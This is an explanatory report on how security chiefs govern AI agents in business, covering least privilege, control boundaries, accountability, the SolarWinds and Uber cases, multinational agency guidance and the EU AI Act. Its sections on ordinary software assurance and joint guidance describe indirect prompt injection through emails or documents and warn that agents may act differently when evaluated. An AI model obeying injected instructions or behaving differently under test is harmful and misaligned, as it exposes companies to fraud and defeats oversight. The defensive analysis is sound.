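# What CISOs are expected to assess in AI agents deployed in business

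## CISOs, AI agents and what a deployment consists of

A chief information security officer (CISO) is the executive responsible for the policies, staff and technology that protect an organisation's systems and data. The title dates from 1995, when Citicorp appointed Steven Katz after a major hacking incident, and it is now standard in large organisations. *Cybersecurity governance*, a section of the New York Codes, Rules and Regulations, requires every financial company covered by the state's cybersecurity rules to designate a CISO, who reports in writing at least once a year to the company's senior governing body.

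The same New York rules show fairly well what CISOs have traditionally assessed. According to a summary by the compliance vendor ComplianceForge, a company must arrange a yearly penetration test, in which skilled testers try to break into its systems. It must also keep audit trails, review access rights at least yearly, follow application security procedures and keep its risk assessment up to date. Most CISOs also vet the suppliers that hold company data and lead the response to incidents. Nearly all of this work concerns people with accounts or programs that follow fixed code.

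An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through other software, with limited human intervention. Companies now run agents that hold credentials, read internal data and change records. They look to the CISO to judge whether a given agent is safe to run, even where they disagree about who owns the risk. In *CISOs Build Practical Playbook for Governing Agentic AI*, Damore (2026) reported that more than 30 CISOs had met weekly earlier in the year through a peer group called the CyberRisk Collaborative and had produced a toolkit on governing and securing agents.

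### The parts of an agent

The core of most current agents is a large language model (LLM), software that takes in text and produces text. An LLM can write that an invoice is correct, but it can pay the invoice only through the rest of the agent.

IMDA, Singapore's digital regulator, sets out the usual parts of an agent in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). According to a summary on the legal news site Mondaq, there are five: a model that does the reasoning; instructions that define the agent's role and limits; memory of earlier interactions; the ability to plan a task as a series of steps; and tools for writing to files and databases or operating other systems. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which cyber security agencies from five countries wrote jointly in 2026, has a similar list that also includes external data sources,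 the triggers that set an agent to work, and the agent's privileges, meaning what it is allowed to do.

To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, which is a short structured request, for example to find a certain purchase order. Because the model cannot access a database directly, ordinary software around it runs the request with the agent's credentials and returns the result as text. The model then processes everything it has so far and writes the next tool call. This loop continues until the model's output marks the task as finished.

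Most companies rent the model from an AI developer, and thousands of other customers may rent the same one. Each company has its own instructions, tools, permissions and data. A CISO therefore has to assess the deployment, meaning one agent as it runs in one organisation, with its model, instructions, tools, permissions, data, users and safeguards. Two companies using the same model can face quite different risks if one company's agent drafts memos and the other's can alter the payroll.

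*AI Agents Are Here. Security Must Be an Accelerator for AI Transformation*, an opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine, recommends recording who created each agent, how they built it, what data it reaches, which tools it can use and whether it can communicate with other agents. According to the article, a static list of agents goes out of date almost at once because people keep copying and modifying them.

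### The invoice agent: an invented example

A hypothetical manufacturer has about 2,000 suppliers and receives about 300 invoices a day. It deploys an agent in its accounts-payable department to read supplier emails, look up purchase orders, update supplier records and prepare payments. Six clerks use the agent and check the payments it drafts, and the finance manager releases the money. The model comes from an outside provider. The agent keeps short notes on each supplier in its memory, such as where the invoice number usually appears on the page. Its written instructions are to update suppliers' contact details itself and to pass any change of bank details to a clerk.

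The agent has four tools, and the company has given it an account in each of the systems behind them.

| Tool | What the task requires | What the agent's account permits |
|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | Read messages to the accounts-payable address | Read everything in that mailbox; no sending |
| Purchase orders | Find the order that an invoice cites | Read every purchase order |
| Supplier records | Update contact details | Read and change every field, bank details included |
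| Payment system | Prepare a payment for checking | Create draft payments; no release |

A packaging supplier emails an invoice for €4,800 and mentions that its accounts office has a new telephone number. The email triggers a run, and software passes the model one long text containing the company's instructions, descriptions of the four tools, the notes on this supplier, and the email with the text of its attachment. The model first writes a tool call to look up the purchase order cited on the invoice. The purchase-order system confirms that the agent's account may read orders and returns the entry, which is for 400 cartons at €12 each. The total of €4,800 matches the invoice.

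The model then writes a second tool call to replace the telephone number. The supplier database checks the account's permission, overwrites the old number and logs the change under the agent's name. No person has looked at this change to a company record. A third call creates a draft payment. In the afternoon a clerk compares the draft with the invoice, and the finance manager releases the payment.

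This division of labour is common. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry association, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals in January, with funding from Token Security, an agent security vendor. It found that 53% let agents act alone on low-risk tasks and have people review riskier ones, while 13% run agents with full autonomy.

The access in the third row of the table violates least privilege, the long-standing security rule that an agent gets only the access its approved task requires. Changing telephone numbers doesn't require write access to bank details. The invented company makes the common excuse that its database grants access by record, not by field, and nobody has built finer controls. The Australian Signals Directorate strongly emphasizes least privilege, reasoning that an agent's privileges directly determine how much risk it can introduce. One of its examples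 of overly broad access is an email assistant that can write to any inbox.

So only a sentence in the agent's instructions keeps it away from bank details. The model will usually follow that sentence, but nothing outside the model enforces it. By contrast, if the model writes a tool call to release a payment, the payment system blocks it because the agent's account lacks permission. A point where software outside the model permits or blocks an action, regardless of the model's output, is a control boundary. TechTarget's *AI agents are running wild* recommends building agents around control boundaries, so that the model only proposes an action and a separate, simple service or a human checks the permission before anything changes.

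Few companies seem able to stop an AI system's risky action before it runs. Cybersecurity Insiders' *2026 AI Risk and Readiness Report* (2026) surveyed 1,253 cybersecurity professionals, and only 9% said their organisation could do this. Another 24% said they could prevent some actions. The remaining two thirds would find the action in the logs afterwards or could not see agents' actions at all. Netskope, which distributes the report, sells controls of this kind.

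### Why ordinary software assurance fits agents badly

If a conventional invoice program rejects a wrong total in a test, it will keep rejecting that total until someone changes the code. Annual tests and annual access reviews make sense for software that behaves this consistently.

An agent can respond to the same request with different actions. The Australian Signals Directorate gives three causes: chance in the model's behaviour, differences in the surrounding text that the model receives, and changes in the systems it works with. Chance plays a part because an LLM builds its output piece by piece, usually drawing each piece at random from likely candidates. One different draw early on can lead to a different tool call. The surrounding text varies because the notes in the invoice agent's memory grow every day and suppliers word their emails differently.

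Because of this, an agent can pass every test and still make mistakes daily in use. Suppose the invoice agent mishandles one run in a hundred, independently and at random. A tester who does 100 runs has a 37% chance (0.99 to the power of 100) of seeing no fault. If the agent processed 300 invoices a day, it would mishandle about three of them.

The same problem applies to red teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to make a system fail. Red teaming is the closest equivalent to a penetration test, and for the invoice agent it might mean sending a copy of the agent several hundred doctored invoices and watching what it does with them. This can prove that a weakness exists but can't rule one out, because failed attempts show only that those attempts didn't work on those runs.

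Ordinary text can also act as an instruction. Conventional software keeps its code separate from the data it processes, so it simply stores or displays a sentence in the body of an email. An LLM receives the company's instructions and the supplier's email as parts of the same text, and nothing guarantees that it will follow the first and treat the second only as information. An attacker can exploit this through indirect prompt injection, which places instructions in content the agent reads, such as an email or document. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a phishing email that induces an agent monitoring a mailbox to download malware. TechTarget gives an example closer to the invoice agent, in which a document contains a hidden instruction to forward invoices elsewhere. That instruction would have no effect on the invoice agent, which cannot send email, but a hidden instruction about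 bank details might affect its work.

Anyone who knows the accounts-payable address can send text to the invoice agent without having an account or breaking into anything. A CISO therefore can't sort threats only by who can log in to a system, as in traditional access reviews.

Finally, an agent can act on its errors. A chatbot that misreads an invoice produces a wrong sentence, which a clerk may notice before acting on it. When the invoice agent makes the same mistake, the consequence depends on which tool call comes next. If it drafts a payment for the wrong amount, a clerk and the finance manager still have to approve it. If it changes the supplier record, the error takes effect at once, and later payments may rely on it. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the deletion of important data as an example of the harm one bad decision can do, and warns that agents can work faster than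 people can monitor them. In the Cybersecurity Insiders survey, 37% of respondents reported that an AI tool had caused an operational problem in the past year, though for most of them it was minor; 8% of all respondents reported significant disruption.

### How many companies run agents, and how many test them

The best-documented adoption figures come from McKinsey, a consultancy that sells advice on AI. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, surveyed 1,719 people at companies of all sizes in May and June. Among respondents at companies with annual revenue of $1 billion or more, 40% said their company was scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller companies the share stayed at 22%. The shares were much lower within any single function. IT had the highest, with 12% of all respondents saying their company was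 scaling agents there, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, which reports on the same survey.

Other counts differ, mostly because they measure different things. TechTarget cites a February 2026 Microsoft report in which 80% of Fortune 500 companies had active agents, but a company with a single small agent would count. Microsoft also sells both agents and tools for securing them. Cybersecurity Insiders found that 24% of organisations had agents in limited production, 9% had them at scale, and 34% were only experimenting with them. A large minority of big companies probably now depend on agents for some real work, and most have probably at least tried them.

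Evidence on testing is thinner, and all of it comes from firms with a commercial interest. HackerOne (2026), which sells security testing, surveyed more than 300 security leaders at companies with revenue of at least $250 million and found that 66% formally tested 61% or more of their AI systems. That figure covers all kinds of AI and machine-learning systems, so it is weak evidence about agents. It may also overstate how much companies test in general, because HackerOne included only respondents who help to track, manage or test such systems. Among organisations that tested less widely, 89% reported an attack or a vulnerability, compared with 84% of all respondents. The press release's headline, that 89% of organisations lacking testing report more frequent attacks, should therefore be read with caution.

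The figure most specific to agents is also the least favourable. SecurityInfoWatch's *NeuralTrust Survey Finds CISOs Struggling to Secure AI Agents* reports that 19% of organisations surveyed by NeuralTrust, another vendor of agent security, conducted adversarial testing (another name for red teaming), and 42% monitored what their agents did. The sample was small. NeuralTrust's *The State of AI Agent Security 2026* (2026) reports 164 respondents for its question on deployment. The answers probably date from 2025, so the true share may well have risen since.

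All these surveys depend on what respondents know about their own companies, and their knowledge of agents is patchy. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey, 68% of respondents said they were highly confident that they could see the agents in their organisation, but 82% had discovered at least one previously unknown agent in the past year, and 41% said this had happened more than once.

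## Who answers for what an agent does

If the security team has never heard of an agent, probably nobody has agreed to answer for it. Companies also disagree about who answers for the agents they do know about, partly because "responsible" has several meanings. It can describe the clerk who checks a payment or the company that has to compensate a supplier.

### Four kinds of responsibility

Someone who operates a control carries out or maintains a safeguard, such as checking a draft payment or reviewing what an account can do. Someone who owns a risk has the authority to decide, on the organisation's behalf, whether to accept it, reduce it or stop the activity that causes it. Someone who is accountable for an outcome has to explain it to superiors and see that someone puts it right, whoever made the mistake. Legal liability means that a court or regulator can order a person or company to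 pay compensation or a penalty.

Suppose the invoice agent misreads an email and overwrites a supplier's bank details, against its written instructions. It then drafts a payment of €4,800 to the new account. The clerk checks the amount against the invoice but does not check the account number, and the finance manager releases the money, which goes to a stranger. In this case, the four kinds of responsibility fall on different people.

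| Kind of responsibility | Who has it | What it involves here |
|---|---|---|
| Operating a control | The clerk, the finance manager, the database administrator and the security team | Checking drafts, releasing payments, setting permissions in the supplier database, reviewing the agent's access |
| Owning the risk | The finance director, who asked for the agent | Deciding whether to run it while its account can change bank details |
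| Accountability for the outcome | The finance director | Explaining the lost payment to the board and getting the supplier paid |
| Legal liability | The company | Paying the supplier what it is still owed |

The finance director decides whether to accept the risk before anything goes wrong and answers for the outcome afterwards, but these two roles can fall to different people. If she leaves the company in between, her successor is accountable for supplier payments from the first day and may never have heard of the risk she accepted.

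The last row is the least certain. Paying a stranger doesn't normally settle a debt, so the company most likely still owes the supplier €4,800, though the details depend on the contract and the country. Whether the company can recover anything from the model's provider depends on another contract. The agent can't be liable, because it isn't a legal person.

The CISO has a fairly small share of the responsibility for what an agent does. The security team reviews the agent's access, and the CISO answers for how well it does so. Many people would give the CISO much more responsibility.

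### The argument from credentials

The argument for making the CISO answer for agents' behaviour is that an agent can change a company's systems only by using the company's credentials (accounts, passwords and digital keys), and the security department controls what those credentials can do. On this view, if an agent does harm, security gave it the means, so the CISO should answer for the result.

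Agents mostly act through company credentials, as the invoice agent does, but some can do damage just by producing words. In Help Net Security's *Bellini Capital CISO on AI security governance and the limits of patching*, Brian Blakley, the CISO at Bellini Capital, describes a pilot of an agent that telephones customers. Such an agent could promise a discount the company doesn't offer. It would need no access beyond a phone line, and a review of its permissions would find nothing wrong.

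In practice, security teams often don't govern what credentials can do. Harsh Doshi, who leads AI security products at Zscaler, wrote in an opinion article for GeekWire that companies deploying agents in 2024 and 2025 treated access as a configuration detail and left it to technical teams, which granted broad permissions to avoid delays. One CISO he works with found an agent that could read and change data in the financial reporting system, the customer database and the platform for external communications. No one had formally approved that combination. Zscaler sells security products, and a single anecdote can't show how common this is, but the invoice agent's needless access to bank details is the same problem on a smaller scale. The CISO can object to that access, but fixing the supplier database takes another department's staff and money. It would be unfair to make a CISO answer for access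 they have no power to refuse or withdraw.

Even if both claims were true, the conclusion wouldn't follow, because setting an account's limits doesn't give someone control over what happens within them. Nobody blames the CISO when a clerk with proper access approves the wrong invoice.

One could reasonably reply that a clerk has training, a manager and some common sense, whereas an agent is software, which companies expect their technical departments to vouch for. An agent can also repeat one misreading across hundreds of records before anyone notices. I think these differences show that security should watch agents closely and be able to stop them, but they are a much weaker reason for security to judge whether each result was correct.

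### An insurer's agent that stays within its permissions

In another invented case, an insurer lets an agent amend household policies in response to customers' messages. A customer writes that she will be working abroad for three months while her sister lives in the house. The agent records the house as unoccupied, which removes the cover for water damage. Six weeks later a pipe bursts and the insurer rejects the claim.

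A security analyst who read the logs would find nothing suspicious. The agent used its own account to open the policy of a customer who had written in, and it changed a field it had permission to change. No attacker was involved. To spot the mistake, someone would have to compare the change with the customer's message and know that a house with a relative living in it counts as occupied. That rule is familiar to the insurer's policy staff but probably not to its security staff.

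Understanding an agent's mistake takes both the security team's knowledge of its access and the business's knowledge of the outcome. Without the logs, the policy staff might treat the complaint as a single slip. The logs could show them that the agent had marked 400 other houses as unoccupied in the same month, but only the policy staff could say how many of those entries were wrong.

A better safeguard than tighter permissions would be to have a person confirm any change that reduces a customer's cover. If the agent couldn't change the occupancy field, the insurer would lose much of the benefit of having it. The security team could help to build the confirmation step as a control boundary outside the model and test that it works. But somebody who understands insurance has to decide which changes reduce cover and how many wrong changes the insurer can tolerate.

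Responsibility depends on what failed. If the business specified the confirmation step and the software let the change through anyway, the people who run that control are responsible, and the CISO may be one of them. If nobody specified such a step, the head of policy administration, who authorised the agent to make these changes, is mainly responsible. The security team would share the blame if it had seen the agent misread similar messages in testing and told nobody.

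### Blakley's three roles

In the same October 2026 interview, Help Net Security asked Blakley whose budget pays when an agent deletes records or emails the wrong customer data, and whose name goes in the report to the board. He drew his answer from the telephone pilot. Before the agent called any customers, a committee on AI and data governance had to decide who would be responsible for the consequences if it said the wrong thing.

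Blakley separates three kinds of responsibility. Financial responsibility depends on where the funding comes from, which may be a business unit, the technology budget, a reserve for incidents or an insurance policy. Operational responsibility belongs to the IT, security and legal teams, which restore systems, investigate and deal with regulatory obligations. Executive accountability belongs to the business owner who authorised the agent to act. The CISO answers for the security controls, just as the chief information officer (CIO) and the chief technology officer (CTO) answer for theirs.

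Under this scheme, the insurer's head of policy administration would explain the rejected claim to the board, and probably pay for the correction from that department's budget. The IT and security teams would trace the other affected policies and restore them. The CISO would have to show that the agent's access matched what the company had approved and that the logs were complete.

The three roles only roughly match the four kinds of responsibility. Blakley's operational role includes repair work after an incident as well as operating a control. His financial role concerns which internal budget bears the cost, and doesn't affect whom the customer can sue. He covers risk ownership elsewhere in the interview, saying that a company should count a material risk as handled only if someone has addressed it or the accountable business owner has explicitly accepted it. He adds that signing to accept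 a risk usually leaves the company as exposed as before. This applies to any residual risk a company takes on when it approves an agent.

He also suggests that an agent should need approval wherever a person doing the same job would, for instance before making a customer an offer or giving out customer data. This test is easy to apply because companies already have rules about what their staff may do. At the insurer, if a junior employee has to ask a supervisor before reducing cover, the agent would have to ask too. The test is less helpful where a company relies on its employees' common sense. For example, few insurers have a written rule against treating a house as empty while someone's sister is living in it.

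Blakley's scheme seems to me the most sensible of the published answers, but the evidence for it is slight. It comes from one experienced CISO and a pilot that he describes as a business success. He reports no incident that tested the division of roles, and he says many organisations have written nothing down.

### Should the CISO lead, or a committee?

Some in the industry want the CISO to have a larger role. James Robinson, the CISO of the security company Netskope, argues in Raconteur that governance should let CISOs see and control how AI is used and enforce the rules for it. He says that departments are adopting AI separately, employees use tools the company hasn't approved, often with senior managers' consent, and good practice doesn't spread. In his view, a CISO who can see AI use across the whole company can find the gaps and help each department use AI safely, rather than simply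 refusing.

This is a good argument for one office keeping an overall view. But Robinson is mostly talking about staff who may leak confidential data through AI tools. Blocking such a leak prevents the harm, so the security control and the desired outcome are almost the same, unlike with the insurer's agent. The article also describes Netskope's products at some length, so it isn't a neutral view of what CISOs need.

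Deloitte, a consultancy that advises companies on these questions, recommends shared responsibility with one accountable owner. It describes the CISO as someone who makes sure the right owners and controls are in place, without becoming "the default owner of the business outcome". It also recommends that each significant use of AI have a business owner, a technical owner and an owner for risk oversight. Companies should record in writing who can approve a deployment, who can pause or restrict it, and whom they must consult or inform.

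The power to pause an agent is especially useful to a CISO. At the manufacturer, the finance director could decide whether to run the invoice agent, while the CISO could suspend the agent's accounts at any hour on signs of trouble. A suspension would delay payments to suppliers, so the two should agree beforehand what counts as trouble and who can switch the agent back on.

Blakley's own model also uses a committee, in which business owners, operations staff, the CIO, the CTO and the CISO vet every AI project. When the committee handles restrictions on AI tools, he says, the business owners and the CIO define what the business needs, the CTO judges whether the technology fits, and the CISO sets the limits. Such a committee would have had a fair chance of catching the insurer's problem in advance, because it brings together people who see what an agent can access and people who see the outcome.

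A committee can approve an agent, but committees are worse at answering for what happens afterwards, so one person has to be accountable for it. In GeekWire, Doshi says he has watched the parties blame one another in real incidents, though he is recalling conversations and doesn't name the companies. The vendor blames the customer's deployment decisions, IT blames the specification of the task, the business unit blames the technical configuration, and the CISO blames the business unit. Each of these excuses could be partly true of the invoice agent, which makes the argument hard to settle.

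The disagreement is over who decides when a department wants an agent and the CISO objects. Blakley and Deloitte would generally leave that decision to the business. That seems right when the risk is mostly to the department's own work. It is harder to defend if the agent's credentials would also let an intruder into other departments' systems, because a finance director has no obvious authority to accept a risk on behalf of payroll.

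### What surveys show about ownership

Splunk's *CISO Report 2026* (2026) found that 96% of CISOs were responsible for AI governance and risk management, the most striking figure in favour of CISO leadership. Splunk sells security software and belongs to Cisco. Oxford Economics ran the survey, which questioned 650 CISOs in July and August 2025 (*The CISO Report 2026*, 2026).

The figure probably overstates how much authority CISOs have. Only CISOs answered, and a chief technology officer or finance director at the same company might have claimed the same responsibility. "Responsible" could also mean any of the four things in the table above. Splunk calls CISOs the "de facto AI policy leaders" of their organisations, but also reports that they vet proposed uses of AI on committees with other departments. A CISO with one seat on such a committee could reasonably have answered yes.

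HiddenLayer, which sells security for AI systems, published the best-known figure on disputes. In its 2026 report on AI threats, 73% of organisations reported internal conflict over who owned AI security controls. This is compatible with Splunk's 96%, since a CISO may have formal responsibility while other departments run the systems and hold the budgets. However, the question was about security controls, so the figure doesn't measure how many companies disagree about who answers for an agent's wrong decision. HiddenLayer also benefits if companies conclude that they have neglected AI security.

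Deloitte's most quoted figure, from its January 2026 report *State of AI in the enterprise*, is that only 21% of organisations have mature governance of AI agents. For a different study, Deloitte surveyed 662 senior technology leaders at organisations with annual revenue of at least $1 billion, between December 2025 and February 2026. Only 11% of them named legal, compliance and risk functions as critical to achieving their objectives. That is low, given that the legal team is one of the three teams Blakley relies on after an incident. But the figure reflects how technology leaders see their own goals, and some of them may still work well with lawyers.

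Judging by these surveys, most CISOs now have some responsibility for AI, and many companies haven't settled where that responsibility ends. None of the figures measures who is accountable for what agents do.

### Personal liability: the Brown and Sullivan cases

In the Splunk survey, 78% of CISOs were concerned about their own liability for security incidents, up from 56% a year earlier, according to Help Net Security's *The CISO role keeps getting heavier*. Two American cases, both now over, did much to draw attention to CISOs' personal liability.

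Timothy Brown was the CISO of SolarWinds, a software company hit by a major cyberattack, known as Sunburst, in 2020. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, sued him and the company in October 2023. It alleged "long-standing, pervasive, systemic, and material cybersecurity deficiencies" and false and misleading statements about them, according to NYU Law's record of the case. The law firm Alston & Bird (2025) describes the case as the SEC's first formal action against a CISO.

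In July 2024 the court dismissed part of the case. SolarWinds and Brown asked for judgment on the one remaining claim in April 2025, and the parties reached a preliminary settlement that summer, as Winston & Strawn's *SEC and SolarWinds Litigation Dismissed Following Joint Stipulation* recounts. But the SEC's *Joint Stipulation to Dismiss, and Releases* (2025), filed on 20 November 2025, dismissed the action with prejudice, so the SEC can't bring the same claims again. No court decided whether Brown had broken the law, and neither side admitted wrongdoing or recovered its costs. The SEC (2025) said that it had acted "in the exercise of its discretion" and that the decision did not necessarily reflect its position on any other case.

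Joseph Sullivan's case, by contrast, ended in a conviction that was upheld on appeal. He was chief security officer at Uber in 2016, when intruders took the data of about 57 million users, including roughly 600,000 driving-licence numbers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, was already investigating Uber over an earlier breach. Sullivan authorised paying the intruders $100,000 in Bitcoin, according to Baker Botts' *Ninth Circuit Upholds Conviction of Former Uber Security Chief Joseph Sullivan*. He paid them through Uber's bug bounty programme, which normally rewards outsiders for reporting security flaws, and obtained a non-disclosure agreement from them.

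In October 2022 a jury convicted Uber's former chief security officer of obstructing a federal proceeding and of misprision of a felony (concealing a serious crime). Sidley's *Uber Data Breach Results in Corporate Cooperation and Executive Conviction* (2022) notes that he had deceived Uber's management as well as the government, and that he appeared to be the first corporate executive prosecuted for his response to a data breach. The judge sentenced him to three years' probation and fined him $50,000, according to *Former Chief Security Officer Of Uber Sentenced To Three Years’ Probation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California.

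Sullivan appealed, arguing among other things that the jury should have had to find a "nexus", or direct link, between his conduct and the FTC's proceeding. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected this and upheld the conviction in March 2025. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Order List* (2026) shows that it declined to hear the case on 29 June 2026, so his conviction stands.

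Uber avoided prosecution by agreeing to help the government prosecute Sullivan. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Uber Settles 2016 Hacking Case With DoJ*, the company had already paid $148 million to settle litigation with all 50 states. An executive and a company can therefore face different legal consequences for the same events, and a CISO's interests may not stay aligned with the company's.

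Neither case settles who is liable for what an AI agent does. The SEC sued SolarWinds and Brown mainly over what they told investors about security, and the case ended without a judgment. A jury convicted Sullivan of hiding a breach from investigators, and his appeal was largely about the wording of the obstruction offence. No court in either case had to decide how carefully a CISO must examine software before a company runs it, or whether a CISO is liable when a system makes a bad decision within its permissions.

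The cases are still relevant to what a CISO says about an agent. If the invoice agent sends €4,800 to a stranger and the CISO promptly reports what happened, the facts resemble neither case. The CISO would be at greater risk if the manufacturer had American investors and the CISO had helped assure them that no agent could alter bank details, knowing that this one could. Hiding the lost payment from a regulator already investigating the company would be worse still.

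American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit* reports that, while the SolarWinds case was running, industry leaders feared it would discourage CISOs from documenting weaknesses, because prosecutors or regulators might use honest internal assessments against them. The dismissal has eased that fear but not removed it. Staying silent about weaknesses would be particularly bad with agents. The manufacturer's finance director can't make a sensible decision about the agent's access to bank details unless the security team has told her, preferably in writing, that the access exists.

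## What agencies, supervisors and standards ask to be assessed

Governments, financial supervisors, standards bodies and groups of CISOs have all published lists of what to check, so a security team doesn't need to invent its own. The newer lists deal specifically with agents. The lists overlap a good deal, but ignoring some can lead to a fine, while others may carry no penalty.

### What follows from ignoring each

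Binding duties come from laws and regulators' rules. For example, New York requires financial companies to conduct access reviews and penetration tests, and these requirements apply to the systems an agent works in, whoever or whatever uses them. A regulator can investigate and penalise a company that neglects such duties.

Disregarding official guidance is not an offence in itself. It can still matter after an incident, because a regulator, an insurer or a customer may ask why the company went against the advice of its government's security agency.

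The consequences of not following a voluntary standard are mostly commercial. A large customer may refuse to buy from a supplier without a certificate. If the supplier has promised in a contract to keep one, losing it breaches the contract.

Peer practice is what other companies do. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises the conduct of financial firms, sometimes publishes accounts of it. The FCA's *Cyber Coordination Group insights 2025* (2026) summarises discussions in a programme of up to 140 firms, on subjects including AI and cyber security, and states that it adds no regulatory expectations. A firm can ignore peer practice without penalty, but it may later struggle to justify doing far less than its peers.

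The Australian Government has added a section on agents to its technical standard for AI, setting out what public agencies "must" and "should" do. Agencies must give each agent its own identity and set minimum technical requirements for kill switches, which shut an agent down. A private manufacturer does not have to follow the standard but may find it a useful example.

### The joint guidance and its five categories of risk

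*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* probably has the broadest official backing of any document on agents. The Australian Signals Directorate published it on 1 May 2026 with five other agencies: the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Security Agency in the United States, and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

The agencies sort the risks into five categories: privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability. They group their recommended checks by stage of an agent's life instead, so matching checks to risk categories, as the following paragraphs do, takes some interpretation. They wrote the chapters on deployment and operation partly for the companies that run agents.

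Privilege risks arise when an agent has too much access, or when an intruder steals its credentials and acts under its name. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend checking that each agent has its own identity, that its access follows least privilege, and that other systems verify that access at every request. They also recommend keeping a register of approved agents and regularly comparing it with the agents actually running.

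Design and configuration risks come from how a company sets up an agent. If the agent's permissions are checked only when it starts, it may keep access that someone has since withdrawn. A third-party component may also bring privileges that nobody reviewed. The company should check where such components come from, limit the agent to approved tools and versions, and ensure that the agent stops and asks a person when a case is uncertain. The manufacturer could test whether withdrawn access still works by suspending the agent's account during a run and checking whether the next tool call fails.

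Behaviour risks are harmful actions that the agent's designers didn't foresee or that an attacker induces. The agencies recommend comparing the agent's current goals with the approved ones, checking whether its actions match its stated intentions, and regularly trying to get it to bypass its safeguards. They also say that people, not the agent, should decide in advance which actions need human approval. They warn that agents may behave differently during an evaluation, so a clean result is weaker evidence that the agent is safe.

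Structural risks arise from the connections between agents, tools and outside services. One component's error can become the next component's input, and a faulty loop of requests can exhaust a system's capacity. Recommended checks include validating what tools send back, limiting how many requests an agent can make, and confirming that software interrupts tasks that run too long. The invoice agent's structure is fairly simple because it works alone. Even when working correctly, though, it could draft a wrong payment if the purchase-order system returned the wrong order.

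Accountability risks arise when nobody can work out why something happened. Agents' logs are often enormous and repetitive, and tools may act outside what the company monitors. The company should record which tools an agent used, what information it retrieved and what it then did, and should compare the agent's own reports with independent system logs. It should also set out in its policies who owns the risk and who is legally accountable.

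A single incident can fall into several categories. If the invoice agent misreads an email and overwrites a supplier's bank details, its access was too broad, its behaviour was wrong, and poor logs could make the cause hard to find. The categories work better as a checklist than as a way of sorting incidents, because an assessor who filed this case only under behaviour would leave the overly broad access in place.

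### What the agencies say about evaluating agents

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners write in their guidance that the results of current tests designed for agents can change with small differences in wording, vary by scenario and reflect only part of the conditions in real use. They say this makes it "nearly impossible" to reliably validate an agent's security.

For example, a tester might send the invoice agent 200 doctored emails in formal English and find no fault. The tester would still know little about how the agent handles a chatty email from a supplier the company has used for years, or an invoice in Polish.

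The agencies ask security practitioners and researchers to build test data that represents realistic deployments, use the results to find where agents fail, and share their findings. This is a sensible research programme, but it doesn't give a CISO who must decide next month a pass mark or a recommended number of test runs.

The guidance's earlier advice to developers is more practical, and companies that run agents could use much of it. It recommends testing an agent at different levels of autonomy, with different tools, and with and without other agents present. It also suggests sampling several responses to the same request to show the full range of what the agent can do. The manufacturer could run its agent on the same emails with and without write access to supplier records. If the agent tried to change bank details in 3 runs out of 500, the company would know how often the written instruction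 alone had failed to stop it.

The agencies are less consistent about which lists of attacks to use. For planning a deployment, they recommend the work of the Open Web Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes lists of software risks, and ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems from the American research organisation MITRE. But they also say that ATLAS and OWASP's 2025 list for language models focus on model weaknesses and may miss attacks unique to agents. A CISO can start from these lists, but covering every item on them wouldn't make a test complete.

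### Should agents do only low-risk work?

The agencies' most demanding advice is to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Yet they open the same introduction by saying that agents increasingly support mission-critical work in critical infrastructure and defence.

Financial firms have also adopted agents widely. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports on a survey that the Bank of England and the FCA published on 26 October. Of the 105 firms that answered the full survey, 80% had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out. That figure may not hold for firms that didn't take part. The firms using agents may still be following the advice, because an agent that only gathers papers for a loan officer may be low-risk, even though the papers are sensitive. Some firms want to go further. Applications to the FCA's AI Lab, where firms can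 try out new systems, include several pilots in which agents make payments.

The agencies support the limit largely because they doubt that testing can reliably validate an agent's security. If it can't, a company can't know how often the agent will fail, so it should choose work in which failures do little harm. The agencies conclude that, until methods and standards mature, companies should put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

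However, much useful office work involves something sensitive. A strict reading of the advice would rule out even the invoice agent, because it handles bank details. Leaving the work to clerks carries risk too, since they make mistakes when tired and can be deceived by fraudsters. A blanket limit also doesn't help a bank that exceeded it a year ago and now needs to know which safeguards to add.

The guidance can also be read less strictly. It recommends human approval and agreement between several agents for high-stakes actions, which would be pointless if no company ever gave agents such work. Its conclusion advises beginning with low-risk tasks, which suggests a starting point more than a permanent limit. The law firm Freshfields describes a report in which financial institutions had taken a similar middle course, giving agents individual identifiers, requiring human approval before agents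 dealt with outside systems, and placing controls on transactions, particularly those involving customers' money.

The agencies recommend classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, which makes most sense when a company assesses each action separately. Drafting a payment is fairly low-risk, because a clerk can delete the draft. Changing a telephone number is riskier than it looks, because many companies confirm a change of bank details by ringing the number on file. A fraudster who got the agent to replace that number could then confirm a new bank account himself. So somebody who knows the payment process has to help classify the actions. High-risk actions need a control boundary or a person's approval.

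### The EU AI Act's duties on deployers

Article 26 of the EU AI Act (2024) is the clearest example of a binding duty on companies that use AI. It applies to deployers, meaning organisations that use an AI system under their own authority, but only when the system is high-risk. The Act lists uses that generally qualify as high-risk, including recruitment, credit scoring and pricing life and health insurance. AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products also qualifies.

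A deployer of a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions for use and assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If it controls the input data, it must make sure the data is relevant and sufficiently representative. It must monitor the system, suspend it if it presents a serious risk, report serious incidents, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. An employer must inform workers before using such a system in the workplace. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower).

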